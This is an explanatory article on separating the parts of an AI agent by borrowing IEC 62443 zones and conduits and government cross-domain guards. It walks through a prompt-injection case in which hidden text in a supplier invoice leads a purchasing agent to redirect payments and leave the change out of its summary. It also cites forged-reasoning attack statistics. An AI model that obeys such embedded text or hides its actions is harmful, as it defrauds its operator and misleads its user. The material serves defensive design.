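# Industrial zones and conduits and cross-domain solutions as models for separating the parts of an AI agent

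## The separation problem that plants, classified networks and AI agents share

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or a command line. Many agents spend much of their time reading text that outsiders wrote, and the model that reads it also chooses the next action. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which text the model reads makes it act for the text's author instead of its user or operator.

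One safeguard for an AI agent is to separate the parts exposed to outsiders from the parts that can do harm. Industrial plants and governments have worked on the same problem in their computer networks for decades. Plant operators divide a network into zones and connect them through controlled conduits. Governments link networks of different classification levels only through cross-domain solutions, systems that let selected data pass and block everything else. Engineers designed both methods for sensor readings, files and messages in known formats. The parts of an agent exchange ordinary language, so it is an open question how much of these methods would still work.

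### Two older practices

A water works or a chemical plant runs on controllers, small computers that open valves, start pumps and regulate temperatures. A false command to one of them can burst a vessel or injure a worker. The plant's owner usually also runs an office network, where staff open email, and an intruder who gets into an office laptop may try to reach the controllers from there. Plant operators therefore put a controlled boundary between the two networks. They commonly refer to IEC 62443, the international standard for the security of industrial automation and control systems. As *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) summarises the standard, a zone is a set of assets with the same security requirements, and a conduit is the controlled route by which one zone communicates with another or with an outside network.

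Defence ministries and intelligence agencies keep secret material on separate networks. Total isolation would be safest, but analysts need public data and allies need some of the results, so information has to move between networks. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gives the example of a SECRET analysis system that takes in public data from a less sensitive network. A cross-domain solution at the border blocks all flow by default and passes only data that conforms to a security policy. The agency warns that if these controls are weak, attackers can steal secrets, set up covert channels, corrupt trusted records such as audit logs, or reach a sensitive system through a poorly protected one. Practitioners call the more sensitive or trusted network the high side and the other the low side. Most designs guard the high side against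 the low side, though the agency notes that threats can also start on the high side.

Security engineers distinguish between protecting integrity, which means stopping incoming data or commands from corrupting what the protected side holds or does, and protecting confidentiality, which means stopping secrets from going out. A plant operator worries mostly about integrity, because a rival who can set a boiler's temperature is more dangerous than one who can only read it. The owner of a classified network needs both, because staff can leak documents and imported files can carry malware. A control may serve one aim and do nothing for the other. For example, a link that only lets data into a secret network stops secrets from leaving through it but still admits infected files.

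### How an agent works, and why its instructions and data mix

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system by five steps. The system receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools or other agents, observes the results and revises its plan, and repeats the process until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The paper adds that a human checks in far less often than the system acts.

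An AI agent runs in a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, a short structured request such as "fetch message 14". The program runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. Only the program acts on the outside world, but unless someone has built in a check, it runs any tool call the model returns.

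That growing text is the weakness. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces output by predicting the next token from all the tokens before it. Developers insert markers to show which text is the operator's instruction, which is the user's request and which came back from a tool, but the markers are themselves tokens in the same stream. The boundary is therefore "purely textual", as *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) puts it, and the model has to infer which parts carry authority.

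*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how badly a model infers the role of a piece of text. The researchers wrapped identical copies of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise the markers' effect on the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same in every copy, the classifiers could learn only that effect. The researchers then put an entire short conversation about gardening, including the model's earlier reasoning, inside the markers for a user's message. The style of the reasoning passages outweighed the markers, and the classifiers gave them an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning and 2% of being user text.

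The same team inserted forged reasoning into prompts, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell to 10%. This suggests that the style itself helps the attack succeed.

### One email to a purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer buys bearings, steel and packaging from a few hundred suppliers and uses an AI agent for purchasing. A single model fetches and reads every email in the mailbox the suppliers write to, and it can also send emails, change purchase orders and edit supplier records, including the bank account into which the company pays each supplier.

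A clerk asks the agent to deal with the new supplier mail. One message is an invoice that seems to come from the bearings supplier, with a request to move a delivery by a week. Below the request, a paragraph in white type on a white background is written like an internal note. According to this paragraph, the supplier has changed banks, the accounts department has confirmed the new account by telephone, the record needs updating before today's payment run, and the clerk's summary need not mention any of it.

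1. The program fetches the email and adds its full text, hidden paragraph included, to the stream that already holds the company's instructions and the clerk's request.
2. The model predicts what comes next. On this occasion it produces a call to the tool that edits supplier records, with the attacker's account number filled in.
3. The program checks whether the agent may edit supplier records. It may, so the edit goes through.
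4. The model moves the delivery date and writes the clerk a summary: one invoice received, one delivery moved.
5. That evening the company pays for its bearings, and the money goes to the attacker. The log shows the purchasing agent making an edit of a kind it makes most weeks.

The attacker needed an email address and some idea of how purchasing departments write. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a similar attempt that Barracuda, an email-security company, found in an invoice email. Hidden text in the email instructed the AI assistant that summarises the inbox to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. An employee still had to act on that summary, a step the manufacturer's agent removes.

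Fraud is an old motive for deceptive email, and the volume is large. Microsoft (2026) detected a campaign of more than a million emails between 3 and 5 August 2026 that combined fabricated invoices with impersonated executives, all aimed at human readers.

Security agencies expect the same fraud to happen with AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a scenario involving a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, then modifies contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

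The payment fraud is a failure of integrity. A different email could instead ask the agent to reply with rival suppliers' quoted prices, which would be a failure of confidentiality. This attack also starts with malicious incoming text, because an outsider typically has to get an instruction to an agent before getting secrets out of it. In cross-domain terms, the supplier mailbox is the low side and the order system and supplier records are the high side, with only the model between them.

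Blocking all influence from the mailbox would defeat the agent's purpose, since the company wants a supplier's email to be able to move a delivery date. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that agents often need to take up new instructions as they work, for example from a tool's documentation. They say that whether a new instruction is a useful adjustment or an attack depends on where it came from and how much it changes. The requests to move the delivery and to change the bank account arrived in the same email, but only the delivery request was appropriate for a supplier to make.

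### The NCSC's argument for limiting the damage

People most often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that goes back to the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command, the visitor can type SQL and have the database run it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with an empty slot, and the database interprets the command before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

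In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. The fix for SQL injection works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model makes no such distinction, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to give priority to instructions, mark the data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods all add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

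He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe the attack. A compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, where it recorded usage. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. A user who named the billing file got the compiler to overwrite it, since the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there. The compiler had both the user's permissions and its own, and it used its own when it should have used the user's.

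Programmers can repair a deputy of that kind by making it use the user's permission when it accesses the user's file. David C argues that no equivalent repair exists for a language model, so designers have to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks and accept that some risk remains. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Syed and colleagues reach a similar view from the research literature, that some risk of confusion remains when trusted instructions and outside text share one context. Researchers are, however, working on models that might handle input according to its labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists typed regions of the input and non-executable data blocks among the candidate approaches, but treats the problem as unsolved. David C's wording, "may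 never", allows that such work could succeed.

Measured attack rates do not settle the matter either way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better. But even 0.5% is too high for a safeguard on bank records. At that rate, if attempts were independent, 200 emails would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success, and emails cost almost nothing.

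The practical advice is therefore to put ordinary, non-AI limits on what the system can do. David C writes that once an agent's model reads outside text, the worst case is whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to its tools. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A supplier may ask for a new delivery date but may not edit the company's bank records, so a model reading supplier mail should be unable to edit them either. The six-agency guidance goes further and confines agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the purchasing agent as it stands.

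### What to ask of each older control

Plant operators and governments have spent years building limits of this sort, which is why their methods are attractive. Each method rests on assumptions about what crosses the boundary and what receives it. Using one for an AI agent means stating those assumptions and checking whether they still hold when language crosses the boundary and a model receives it.

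The parameterised query works only if the receiver has a separate place for data, which a language model lacks. The permission check in step 3 of the fraud works only if a request from the agent reflects the wishes of someone entitled to make it, and that is no longer so after the hidden paragraph enters the stream. Taking the bank-details tool away from the agent requires only that the surrounding program refuse calls to tools the agent lacks. Even a thoroughly confused model cannot call the missing tool, but somebody else now has to update the bank details.

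Christodorescu and colleagues describe two common assumptions in computer security that hold less well for AI agents. The first is that the trusted part of a system behaves predictably. A processor's memory protection blocks a forbidden operation every time, but a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find. The second is that there is a clear place to put the check. The purchasing agent changes a bank account through a named tool, which a rule can refer to. If an agent operates the same supplier database by mouse and keyboard, there are only clicks and keystrokes to inspect, and a rule can't reliably identify the ones that redirect a payment.

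## Dividing an agent system into zones and conduits

Plant engineers decide where to divide a network before they choose any firewall, and IEC 62443 gives them a procedure for doing so. Part 3-2 covers how to divide a system and how much protection each division needs. Part 3-3 lists the technical requirements that provide the protection. A team can apply both parts to the purchasing agent, and most of the difficulties come from the zones that contain a language model.

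### The seven steps of Part 3-2

The American edition of the standard, published by the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines a conduit in Part 3-2 as a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and share security requirements (ISA, 2020). A channel is a specific link between assets, so a conduit may hold several links under the same requirements.

The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA) promotes the standard, and ISAGCA's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* shows the procedure as a flow chart with seven steps:

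1. Define the system. The team draws a perimeter around the equipment it wants to protect and lists the access points through it. IEC (2020), the international edition, has a separate requirement for this list.
2. Make an initial risk assessment. The team rates the worst outcome if an attacker takes over each asset.
3. Partition the system into zones and conduits. Every asset has to belong to a zone.
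4. Compare the initial risk with the risk the owner can tolerate. If the risk is tolerable, the team goes straight to step 6.
5. Assess the remaining risks in detail. The team lists threats, with the source, capability and route of each and the assets it could affect. It then sets a target security level for every zone and conduit and records the risk left over.
6. Document the result. The headings that ISA gives for this step include zone and conduit drawings, assumptions about the operating environment, the threat environment, tolerable risk and regulatory requirements.
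7. Obtain the approval of the asset owner, the organisation that will bear the consequences.

In step 2, the team assumes a threat likelihood of one, as ISAGCA explains, so it treats the attack as certain and assesses only the damage. This makes the first pass quick, because the team doesn't have to debate who might attack or how. It estimates likelihood in step 5.

Dividing a system into zones takes judgement. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives an example in *Zones and conduits, protecting our industrial network* (2018). A plant has old Windows computers that display and record data, and controllers that run the machinery. If the engineers put both in one zone, both need the same target security level, and the plant wastes money on one of them. Two zones with a firewall between them work better. INCIBE also recommends splitting a zone when the conduit to it has to carry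 too many protocols.

Engineers often start from the plant's existing hierarchy, with offices at the top and machinery at the bottom. Trout Software's *IEC 62443 zones and conduits explained* treats that hierarchy as only a first draft, because two devices that do the same kind of work belong in different zones if the consequences of losing them differ. OE Digital's *Belden* describes a refinery where nobody had thought of the safety system as a security concern until the team worked through what could shut the process down. The team found the system so critical that it needed a separate zone from the control system.

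### Seven requirements and four levels

Part 3-3 groups its technical requirements under seven foundational requirements. Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026) describe the seven for the electricity sector in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*. Each has a counterpart in the purchasing agent.

| Foundational requirement | What it covers | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control (IAC) | Knowing which person, program or device is connecting | The order system accepts calls only from the agent's own program |
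| Use control (UC) | Limiting what an identified user may do | The agent may move a delivery date but not cancel an order |
| System integrity (SI) | Preventing unauthorised changes to software and data | No outsider can edit the company's standing instructions |
| Data confidentiality (DC) | Preventing disclosure | One supplier's prices never reach another |
| Restricted data flow (RDF) | Dividing the system so that data moves only along permitted routes | Supplier text reaches other parts only through a declared conduit |
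| Timely response to events (TRE) | Detecting, logging and acting on incidents | Staff get an alert when a bank record changes |
| Resource availability (RA) | Keeping the system running under stress or attack | Purchasing continues when someone floods the mailbox |

The strength of each protection depends on the attacker the owner expects. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2024) gives the scale, which starts at level 0 for no particular protection:

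- Security level (SL) 1 protects against casual or coincidental events, such as an operator's mistake.
- SL 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation.
- SL 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specific skills and moderate motivation.
- SL 4 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, extensive resources, specific skills and high motivation.

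Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues place nation states at SL 4 and cite the Industroyer malware as an example. In December 2016 it cut power to about 225,000 customers in Kyiv for an hour by sending commands to circuit breakers in the breakers' own protocol.

An owner rarely needs the same strength in all seven areas. The target security level (SL-T) is therefore a vector, a list of seven numbers in the order of the table. For a zone of boiler controllers an owner might choose:

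SL-T = (IAC 2, UC 2, SI 3, DC 1, RDF 3, TRE 2, RA 3)

The boiler's temperature is not very sensitive, so confidentiality gets a 1. A false command or a stopped controller could injure someone, so integrity and availability get a 3. A single level of 2 would have protected the confidentiality of the readings more than necessary and the commands too little. The same scale also rates the security a product can provide (SL-C) and the security an installation achieves (SL-A), and either can fall short of the target.

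### Restricted data flow and denial by default

Four system requirements (SR) in Part 3-3 deal with restricted data flow. SR 5.1 covers network segmentation. HMS Networks' *Zones and Conduits* (2024) notes that from SL 2 upwards the separation has to be physical, so virtual networks on shared equipment are no longer enough. SR 5.2 covers protection of the zone boundary. SR 5.3 restricts general-purpose messaging between people, and Cisco gives the example of blocking connections from the industrial zone to email servers and social media. SR 5.4 covers application partitioning, which means building software so that its parts can sit in different zones.

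Denial by default falls under SR 5.2. The boundary blocks all traffic except what the owner lists as allowed. IoT Worlds' *IEC 62443 Explained* similarly describes conduits as paths with firewalls and allowlists that restrict traffic to what the plant requires.

How much this achieves depends on how narrow the exceptions are. INCIBE gives the example of SNMP, a protocol for managing network devices. A device has to send alerts to one server and accept management commands from one administrative network. A single rule allowing SNMP in and out of the device would permit both, but it would also permit SNMP traffic that nobody intended. INCIBE recommends two rules, one for outgoing alerts to that server's address and one for management traffic from the administrative network.

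A conduit also needs to check what a sender is asking for, not just who the sender is. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* gives the example of older controllers that obey a command from any sender. An identity check at the boundary controls who gets in, but it cannot distinguish a supplier's technician reading a value from the same technician changing one. The paper therefore uses two rules, one for the identity and one for the command. Because the controller cannot check anything itself, the conduit in front of it enforces both.

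A language model resembles these controllers because text from any sender can steer it, so it is the component least able to check its senders. Both rules again belong in the conduit, where the ordinary program that runs the agent's tool calls can refuse a call based on the context it came from and the action it requests.

SR 5.3 is harder to apply to the purchasing agent. A plant that meets it keeps email out of the control zone, but the agent's job is to read email and act on it. If one model does both, the mailbox is inside the control zone.

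### Thin guidance on building conduits

Part 3-2 requires conduits but gives engineers little help in building them. DNV GL's *Cyber security in the oil and gas industry based on IEC 62443*, a guide that the classification company produced with ABB, Honeywell, Shell, Siemens and others, says it was written partly because the standard defined what to do without fully detailing how, and users found it hard to set the right target levels. The guide appeared in 2017, before the current Part 3-2.

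Even after the new edition, Jaatun and colleagues argue in *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026) that zones, and conduits in particular, still need more detailed discussion of their architecture and implementation. They offer principles for implementing conduits and a flow chart for connecting zones whose security levels may differ. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* adds that a security level sets a target but does not select a rule. An engineer who knows that a zone needs RDF 3 still has to decide which messages to let in.

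The most useful modelling rule here from ISAGCA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits* is that a conduit cannot pass through more than one zone. Data that travels from zone A through zone B to zone C therefore needs two conduits, each with its own checks. The guide also allows sub-zones but not sub-conduits. As a rule of thumb, OT Security Notes' *Zone and Conduit Model* (2026) gives a conduit the higher level of the two zones it joins.

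The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, official cyber security guidance from eight government and police agencies in seven countries, adds rules for the connections. "Operational technology" means computers that control physical processes. The NCSC wants a written business case for each connection, with its purpose, its benefit, the effect of a compromise and the senior person who owns the risk. Systems inside the plant should start every connection, so that no port is open to the outside. An outside technician should connect to an intermediate system, the broker, which relays the session. Where possible, connections should open only when needed.

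Some of these rules work better for agents than others. Opening a connection only when a task needs it works well, because the program can withhold the order-editing tool until a clerk asks for something that requires it. Starting every connection from inside helps much less. In a plant, this rule stops outsiders from probing the network, but the purchasing agent already fetches its own mail, so the hidden paragraph arrives in a message the agent requested.

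### A zone map for the purchasing agent

The perimeter in step 1 encloses the agent and every system it can read or change. Suppliers, the clerk, accounts staff, the bank and the developers who maintain the agent all interact with these systems across the perimeter. The company that hosts the language model may do so too. If the manufacturer rents the model, the program sends the full text of the context across the perimeter every time it requests a prediction.

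Step 2 needs an inventory of assets. The agent has these:

- the model's contexts, meaning the text it works from in each run
- its memory, notes that the program saves from one run and adds to a later one
- a retrieval store, a searchable collection of past mail and company documents
- tools that fetch mail, send replies, edit orders and edit supplier records
- the credentials with which these tools log in
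- the logs

Some of these assets need to be split before they can be assigned to zones. Notes taken while reading supplier mail may repeat a supplier's hidden instruction, so they need a separate memory from notes on company policy. The retrieval store needs the same split, with supplier mail in one collection and company documents in another. If the team doesn't split the memory or the store, everything in it counts as outside text.

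The agent's context is also divided between two models. One, which security engineers call the quarantined model, reads supplier mail and has no tools that change anything. The other, the privileged model, has tools but never reads supplier mail. Both can be copies of the same model, because an ordinary request does not alter a model and nothing passes from one context to the other unless the program copies it.

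The table shows one possible partition, with the worst case for each zone from step 2. The levels are illustrative, because only the manufacturer can say what losses it would tolerate. Each vector lists IAC, UC, SI, DC, RDF, TRE and RA in that order.

| Zone | Assets | Worst case if an attacker controls it | SL-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Supplier mailbox, mail-fetching tool and its credential, quarantined model's context and notes, store of past supplier mail | False dates and order numbers go to the planning zone; rivals' quotes leak | (1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1) |
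| Planning | Privileged model's context and memory, company instructions and documents, tool descriptions | The attacker uses any tool the privileged model has | (2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1) |
| Orders | Order database, tools that edit orders and send replies, their credentials | False orders, late deliveries, misleading replies | (2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2) |
| Payment | Supplier bank records, the tool and credential for editing them, the payment run | The company pays a thief | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2) |
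| Logs | Records of tool calls and of text that crossed a boundary | Nobody can reconstruct a fraud | (2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2) |

The outside-text zone gets a 1 for system integrity because the team assumes that outsiders can corrupt its contents. It gets a 3 for restricted data flow because the corruption must not spread. The original agent edited orders and bank records through one supplier system. They are now in different zones because a wrong delivery date loses the company some production time, while a wrong account number loses it the payment.

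Every route between zones or across the perimeter then needs a conduit. A conduit between two zones gets a vector with the higher of the zones' two numbers at each position. If one end is outside the perimeter, the conduit takes the vector of the zone inside.

| Conduit | What crosses | SL-T |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers to outside text | Emails and attachments | (1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1) |
| Outside text and planning | A message number one way; an order number, a requested date and a category the other | (2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1) |
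| Clerk and planning | The clerk's request; the agent's summary | (2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1) |
| Planning and orders | Tool calls; their results | (2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2) |
| Orders to suppliers | Replies | (2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2) |
| Orders to payment | Amounts due | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2) |
| Accounts staff and payment | Changes to bank details | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2) |
| Payment to bank | Payment instructions | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2) |
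| All zones to logs | Records | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2) |
| Logs to security staff | Records and alerts | (2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2) |
| Model host with outside text and planning | Contexts; predictions | (2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1) |
| Developers to all zones | New instructions, tools and rules | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2) |

No conduit leads from planning to payment, so the program, which denies by default, refuses any attempt by a model to edit a bank record. There is also no direct conduit from outside text to orders, so a supplier's new delivery date has to pass one check on entering the planning zone and another on reaching the order system.

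The table also shows a less obvious route for outside text to reach the privileged model. Order records often have a free-text remarks field, and a clerk may have pasted a supplier's words into it. When the privileged model looks up an order, those words enter its context through the conduit from the order zone, even though that zone has a high integrity target. The program has to drop the field or treat it as outside text.

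Logs carry the same risk because they hold copies of supplier mail. A company that uses a model to review its logs has to place that model in the outside-text zone.

### What changes when a zone contains a language model

A zone needs an enforceable border, physical or logical. In a network, the border can run between two machines or between two programs on one machine. A context window cannot contain such a border, even if its text is carefully marked, so the whole context is a single asset and belongs in the zone of its least trusted text. If a privileged model reads one supplier email, the model and every tool it can call move to the zone for outside text until the program discards that context and starts a new one.

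This makes application partitioning a design decision about contexts. The single-model agent in the earlier fraud cannot meet SR 5.4 because it does not separate reading from acting. The two-model design can meet it, but its privileged model never sees the supplier's wording. That model has to plan from an order number, a date and a category, so it will miss anything the supplier said that doesn't fit those fields.

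*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), divides an agent system in a similar way. It sorts attacks and defences by which of five boundaries is the first where isolation fails: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, one agent and another, or the whole system and its environment. The invoice fraud relied on the basic failure the survey describes at the tool boundary. The survey also describes attacks that poison an agent's memory and so influence it after the conversation ends, which means that discarding a context does not help if its notes go into the next one.

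The survey's boundaries are places where any agent can fail, and a designer has to look at all five, whereas a conduit exists only because someone decided that particular data needs to cross. The survey is a good checklist for step 2, but the partition still has to be based on the consequences in the system at hand.

#### Tools that arrive after the partition

A plant team divides its system into zones and conduits at design time and revises the division when the plant changes, which is why INCIBE describes the work as a continuous cycle. New links already strain the method in the power sector, where companies coordinate thousands of home batteries and solar panels over the internet. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues point out that these connections bypass the traditional network boundaries entirely. But someone still has to order, install and configure each link, which leaves time for a review.

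An agent can gain a connection in the middle of a task. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The program puts each tool's description into the context so that the model can decide whether to use the tool. Jing and colleagues report that these descriptions can sway the model's choices before it has called any tool. A new tool therefore gives the planning zone a new source of text as well as a new action. If an outsider wrote the description, one line of it may be enough to put the privileged model in the outside-text zone.

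Nobody can write the NCSC's business case for a connection that an agent discovers and uses within the same minute. A strict approach freezes the list of tools and sources and treats any addition as a design change that needs a new assessment and the owner's approval. This would barely affect the purchasing agent, which seldom needs a new tool, but a research agent that browses the web would lose most of its value.

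A looser approach is for the owner to approve rules for additions in advance. Any new source of text joins the outside-text zone, and any new tool that can change something stays blocked until a person assigns it to a zone. The quarantined model can then read a web page nobody listed beforehand, and the privileged model gains no new powers on its own. The program has to apply both rules, because a model that assigned its own tools to zones could be manipulated into choosing the wrong one.

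#### Levels that rank attackers by skill

The four security levels are based on the assumption that stronger attacks take more skill and resources. Breaking into a well-configured controller requires expertise and time, so a target of SL 3 keeps out many attackers. Prompt injection weakens this link between an attacker's resources and what the attack can achieve. The attacker who wrote the hidden paragraph needed hardly any resources and would rank at SL 2 at most, yet the attack reached the bank records.

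Even SL 1 is hard to claim for a model on its own. A supplier with no bad intent might write "please use our new account from now on" in an ordinary email, and a confused agent could act on it. SL 1 covers casual events of this kind. Practised attackers succeed more often than beginners, but no published scale relates an attacker's resources to the chance of steering a given model. A target of SI 3 for the planning zone can therefore only mean that an SL 3 attacker cannot get text into the privileged model's context, not that the model would withstand such text.

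The levels keep their usual meaning for the parts of the agent that are ordinary software. Stealing the order-editing tool's credential from a well-run server or forging a login to the payment system takes skill, and the vectors in the tables describe protection against such attacks in the way the standard intends.

Taken literally, an RDF target of 3 would require physical segmentation, with the quarantined model running on separate equipment from the privileged one. That would stop an attacker who had broken into the server, but not harmful text sent through a permitted conduit. A manufacturer that rents its model may also be unable to confirm which equipment serves which context.

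### Partitioning by consequence

The weakness in the levels affects step 5, where the team estimates how likely each attack is, but not step 2, where the team assumes a likelihood of one. A team can keep that assumption for every context that reads outside text and still estimate likelihood for the ordinary software around it. The partition then never depends on how well a model resists injection. This approach is close to David C's advice to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools.

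Under that assumption, the hidden paragraph in the bearings supplier's invoice takes complete control of the quarantined model, which can now return any value. The conduit to the planning zone accepts only an order number, a date and a category from a fixed list, so it cannot carry an account number. The attacker can still name the wrong order and ask for a delay. To limit that, the program takes the sender's address from the mail system, not from the model, and the order tool accepts changes only to that supplier's orders. If the attacker forges the sender's address, the damage is a wrong date on a bearings order.

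This partition leaves the manufacturer with some manual work. When a supplier really changes banks, the quarantined model can only classify the message as "needs a person", and someone in accounts has to open it and call the supplier. That person may be deceived as well. For these decisions, the company uses the same procedure as before it had an agent, with any weaknesses that procedure has.

Partitioning also gives less protection as the useful action and the harmful one become more alike. The purchasing agent divides well because moving a date and changing a bank account are separate operations with very different consequences. Suppose the company wanted an agent to update bank details from supplier emails with no person involved. The least trusted text in the system would then supply the value that could do the most harm, and every possible zone map would have a conduit carrying an account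 number from the mailbox to the payment zone. At step 4 the team would find that the initial risk exceeds what the owner tolerates, and dividing the system further would not lower it.

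## How a cross-domain guard moves data between trust levels

A team that follows IEC 62443 ends up with a list of conduits and a target security level for each, but little advice on how to build them. Government security agencies have published much more on this. Their designs assume that the sender may be hostile and that some of the boundary's components will fail.

### Security domains and the systems that join them

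The Australian Cyber Security Centre defines a security domain as one or more systems operating under a consistent security policy. The policy covers classification, who may receive the information and how they must handle it. An organisation's OFFICIAL and SECRET networks are separate domains. So are two SECRET networks in one organisation if only Australians may read one and allies may read the other. The Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) also counts the internet as a domain, with no defined policy and unbounded risk.

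Most cross-domain solutions (CDS) are either access solutions or transfer solutions.

An access solution lets one person work in several domains from a single device. Only user input and screen output cross the boundary, and files stay where they are. In browse-down, an analyst at a SECRET workstation uses an internet desktop that runs elsewhere. In browse-up, the reverse, a less trusted device is used to view and control a more sensitive system. The centre advises against ever browsing up to a classified system from an untrusted device, because a compromised device could capture the screen and inject commands.

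An access solution would do little to protect an AI agent. If an analyst opens a hostile web page through browse-down, any malware runs on the remote desktop and the analyst sees only an image of the page. But if a model views the same window, the text on the screen enters its context, which is enough for a prompt injection.

A transfer solution moves files or messages from one domain into another, as the purchasing agent's conduits must. If data has to travel both ways, the centre recommends physically separate paths, each with its own filters, because incoming data mainly threatens integrity and outgoing data mainly threatens confidentiality.

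A firewall also sits between networks, but it mostly decides which machines may connect and by which protocols. A firewall that lets a supplier's mail server deliver email may forward an attached invoice without opening it. A cross-domain solution (CDS) permits fewer services, inspects the content of each item and never passes the original network traffic through. It also consists of several trusted subsystems, whereas a gateway is generally one device.

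The guard is the part of a cross-domain solution (CDS) that inspects each item and releases or refuses it. The centre warns that a product sold as a guard may lack some of the controls a full CDS needs.

### An invoice arrives at an isolated network

Suppose the manufacturer takes on defence work and moves its order system to an isolated network. The bearings supplier still emails its invoices as PDFs, and staff want to get the figures into the order system without retyping them. An attacker sends a PDF that contains, besides the invoice, a script, a damaged font that exploits a flaw in PDF readers, and the white-on-white paragraph about a new bank account.

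A server on the low side receives the email, checks where it came from and sends the file through a one-way link, usually a data diode (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction). The centre describes an attack in which someone on the low side sends in malware that leaks secrets by the return path. The one-way link removes that path, which prevents the leak only if no other connection leads out of the high side. The sending server gets no acknowledgement through the link, so it cannot confirm that the file arrived.

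Some designs add a second one-way link further along and do the riskiest work in a small zone between the two links, an arrangement the centre calls a diode sandwich. If an attacker captures a component in that zone, it cannot send data back to the low side or receive anything from the high side.

The next control is the protocol break. The guard ends the incoming connection and keeps only the file and the few facts it needs about the connection. It then opens a new connection on the far side, as Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes for the company's own equipment. This stops attacks on network software, such as malformed packets, and removes data hidden in protocol fields. It assumes that the component facing the sender can survive hostile traffic or that its capture does no further harm. The invoice passes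 through unchanged, including its damaged font.

Encryption can stop the later steps from working, so the centre requires a CDS to decrypt traffic for inspection. A guard has to refuse any password-protected attachment it can't open.

The guard then identifies the file's true type from its structure, because anyone can rename a program to end in ".pdf". This check stops disguised programs and prevents the guard from sending a file to the wrong filter. Some files are valid in two formats at once, so a scanner may treat a file as a picture when the recipient's computer will treat it as an archive. The check only works well with a short list of permitted types. A PDF can also carry attachments, which may be archives containing further files. The guard extracts each one and processes it separately, and it needs limits on depth and total size because an attacker can nest archives many layers deep.

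### Rebuilding the invoice and checking the result

A guard may scan the PDF for known malware, as an ordinary mail filter would, but it relies more on transforming the file. A program opens the PDF, extracts the information the order system needs and writes it to a new file in a much simpler format. That format has no place for the font, the script or the metadata, so the new file doesn't contain them.

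Transformation can discard something users need. For example, a supplier's digital signature covers the exact bytes of the original file, so it will not match the new one. The centre recommends telling users when a CDS will modify their data and how that may affect their work.

The damaged font could also exploit a flaw in the program that opens the PDF, letting the attacker control the program's output. The centre advises resetting, after each session, the components that handle complex data, so that a compromise does not persist. The guard must still treat the output as hostile, and uses two kinds of verification to check it.

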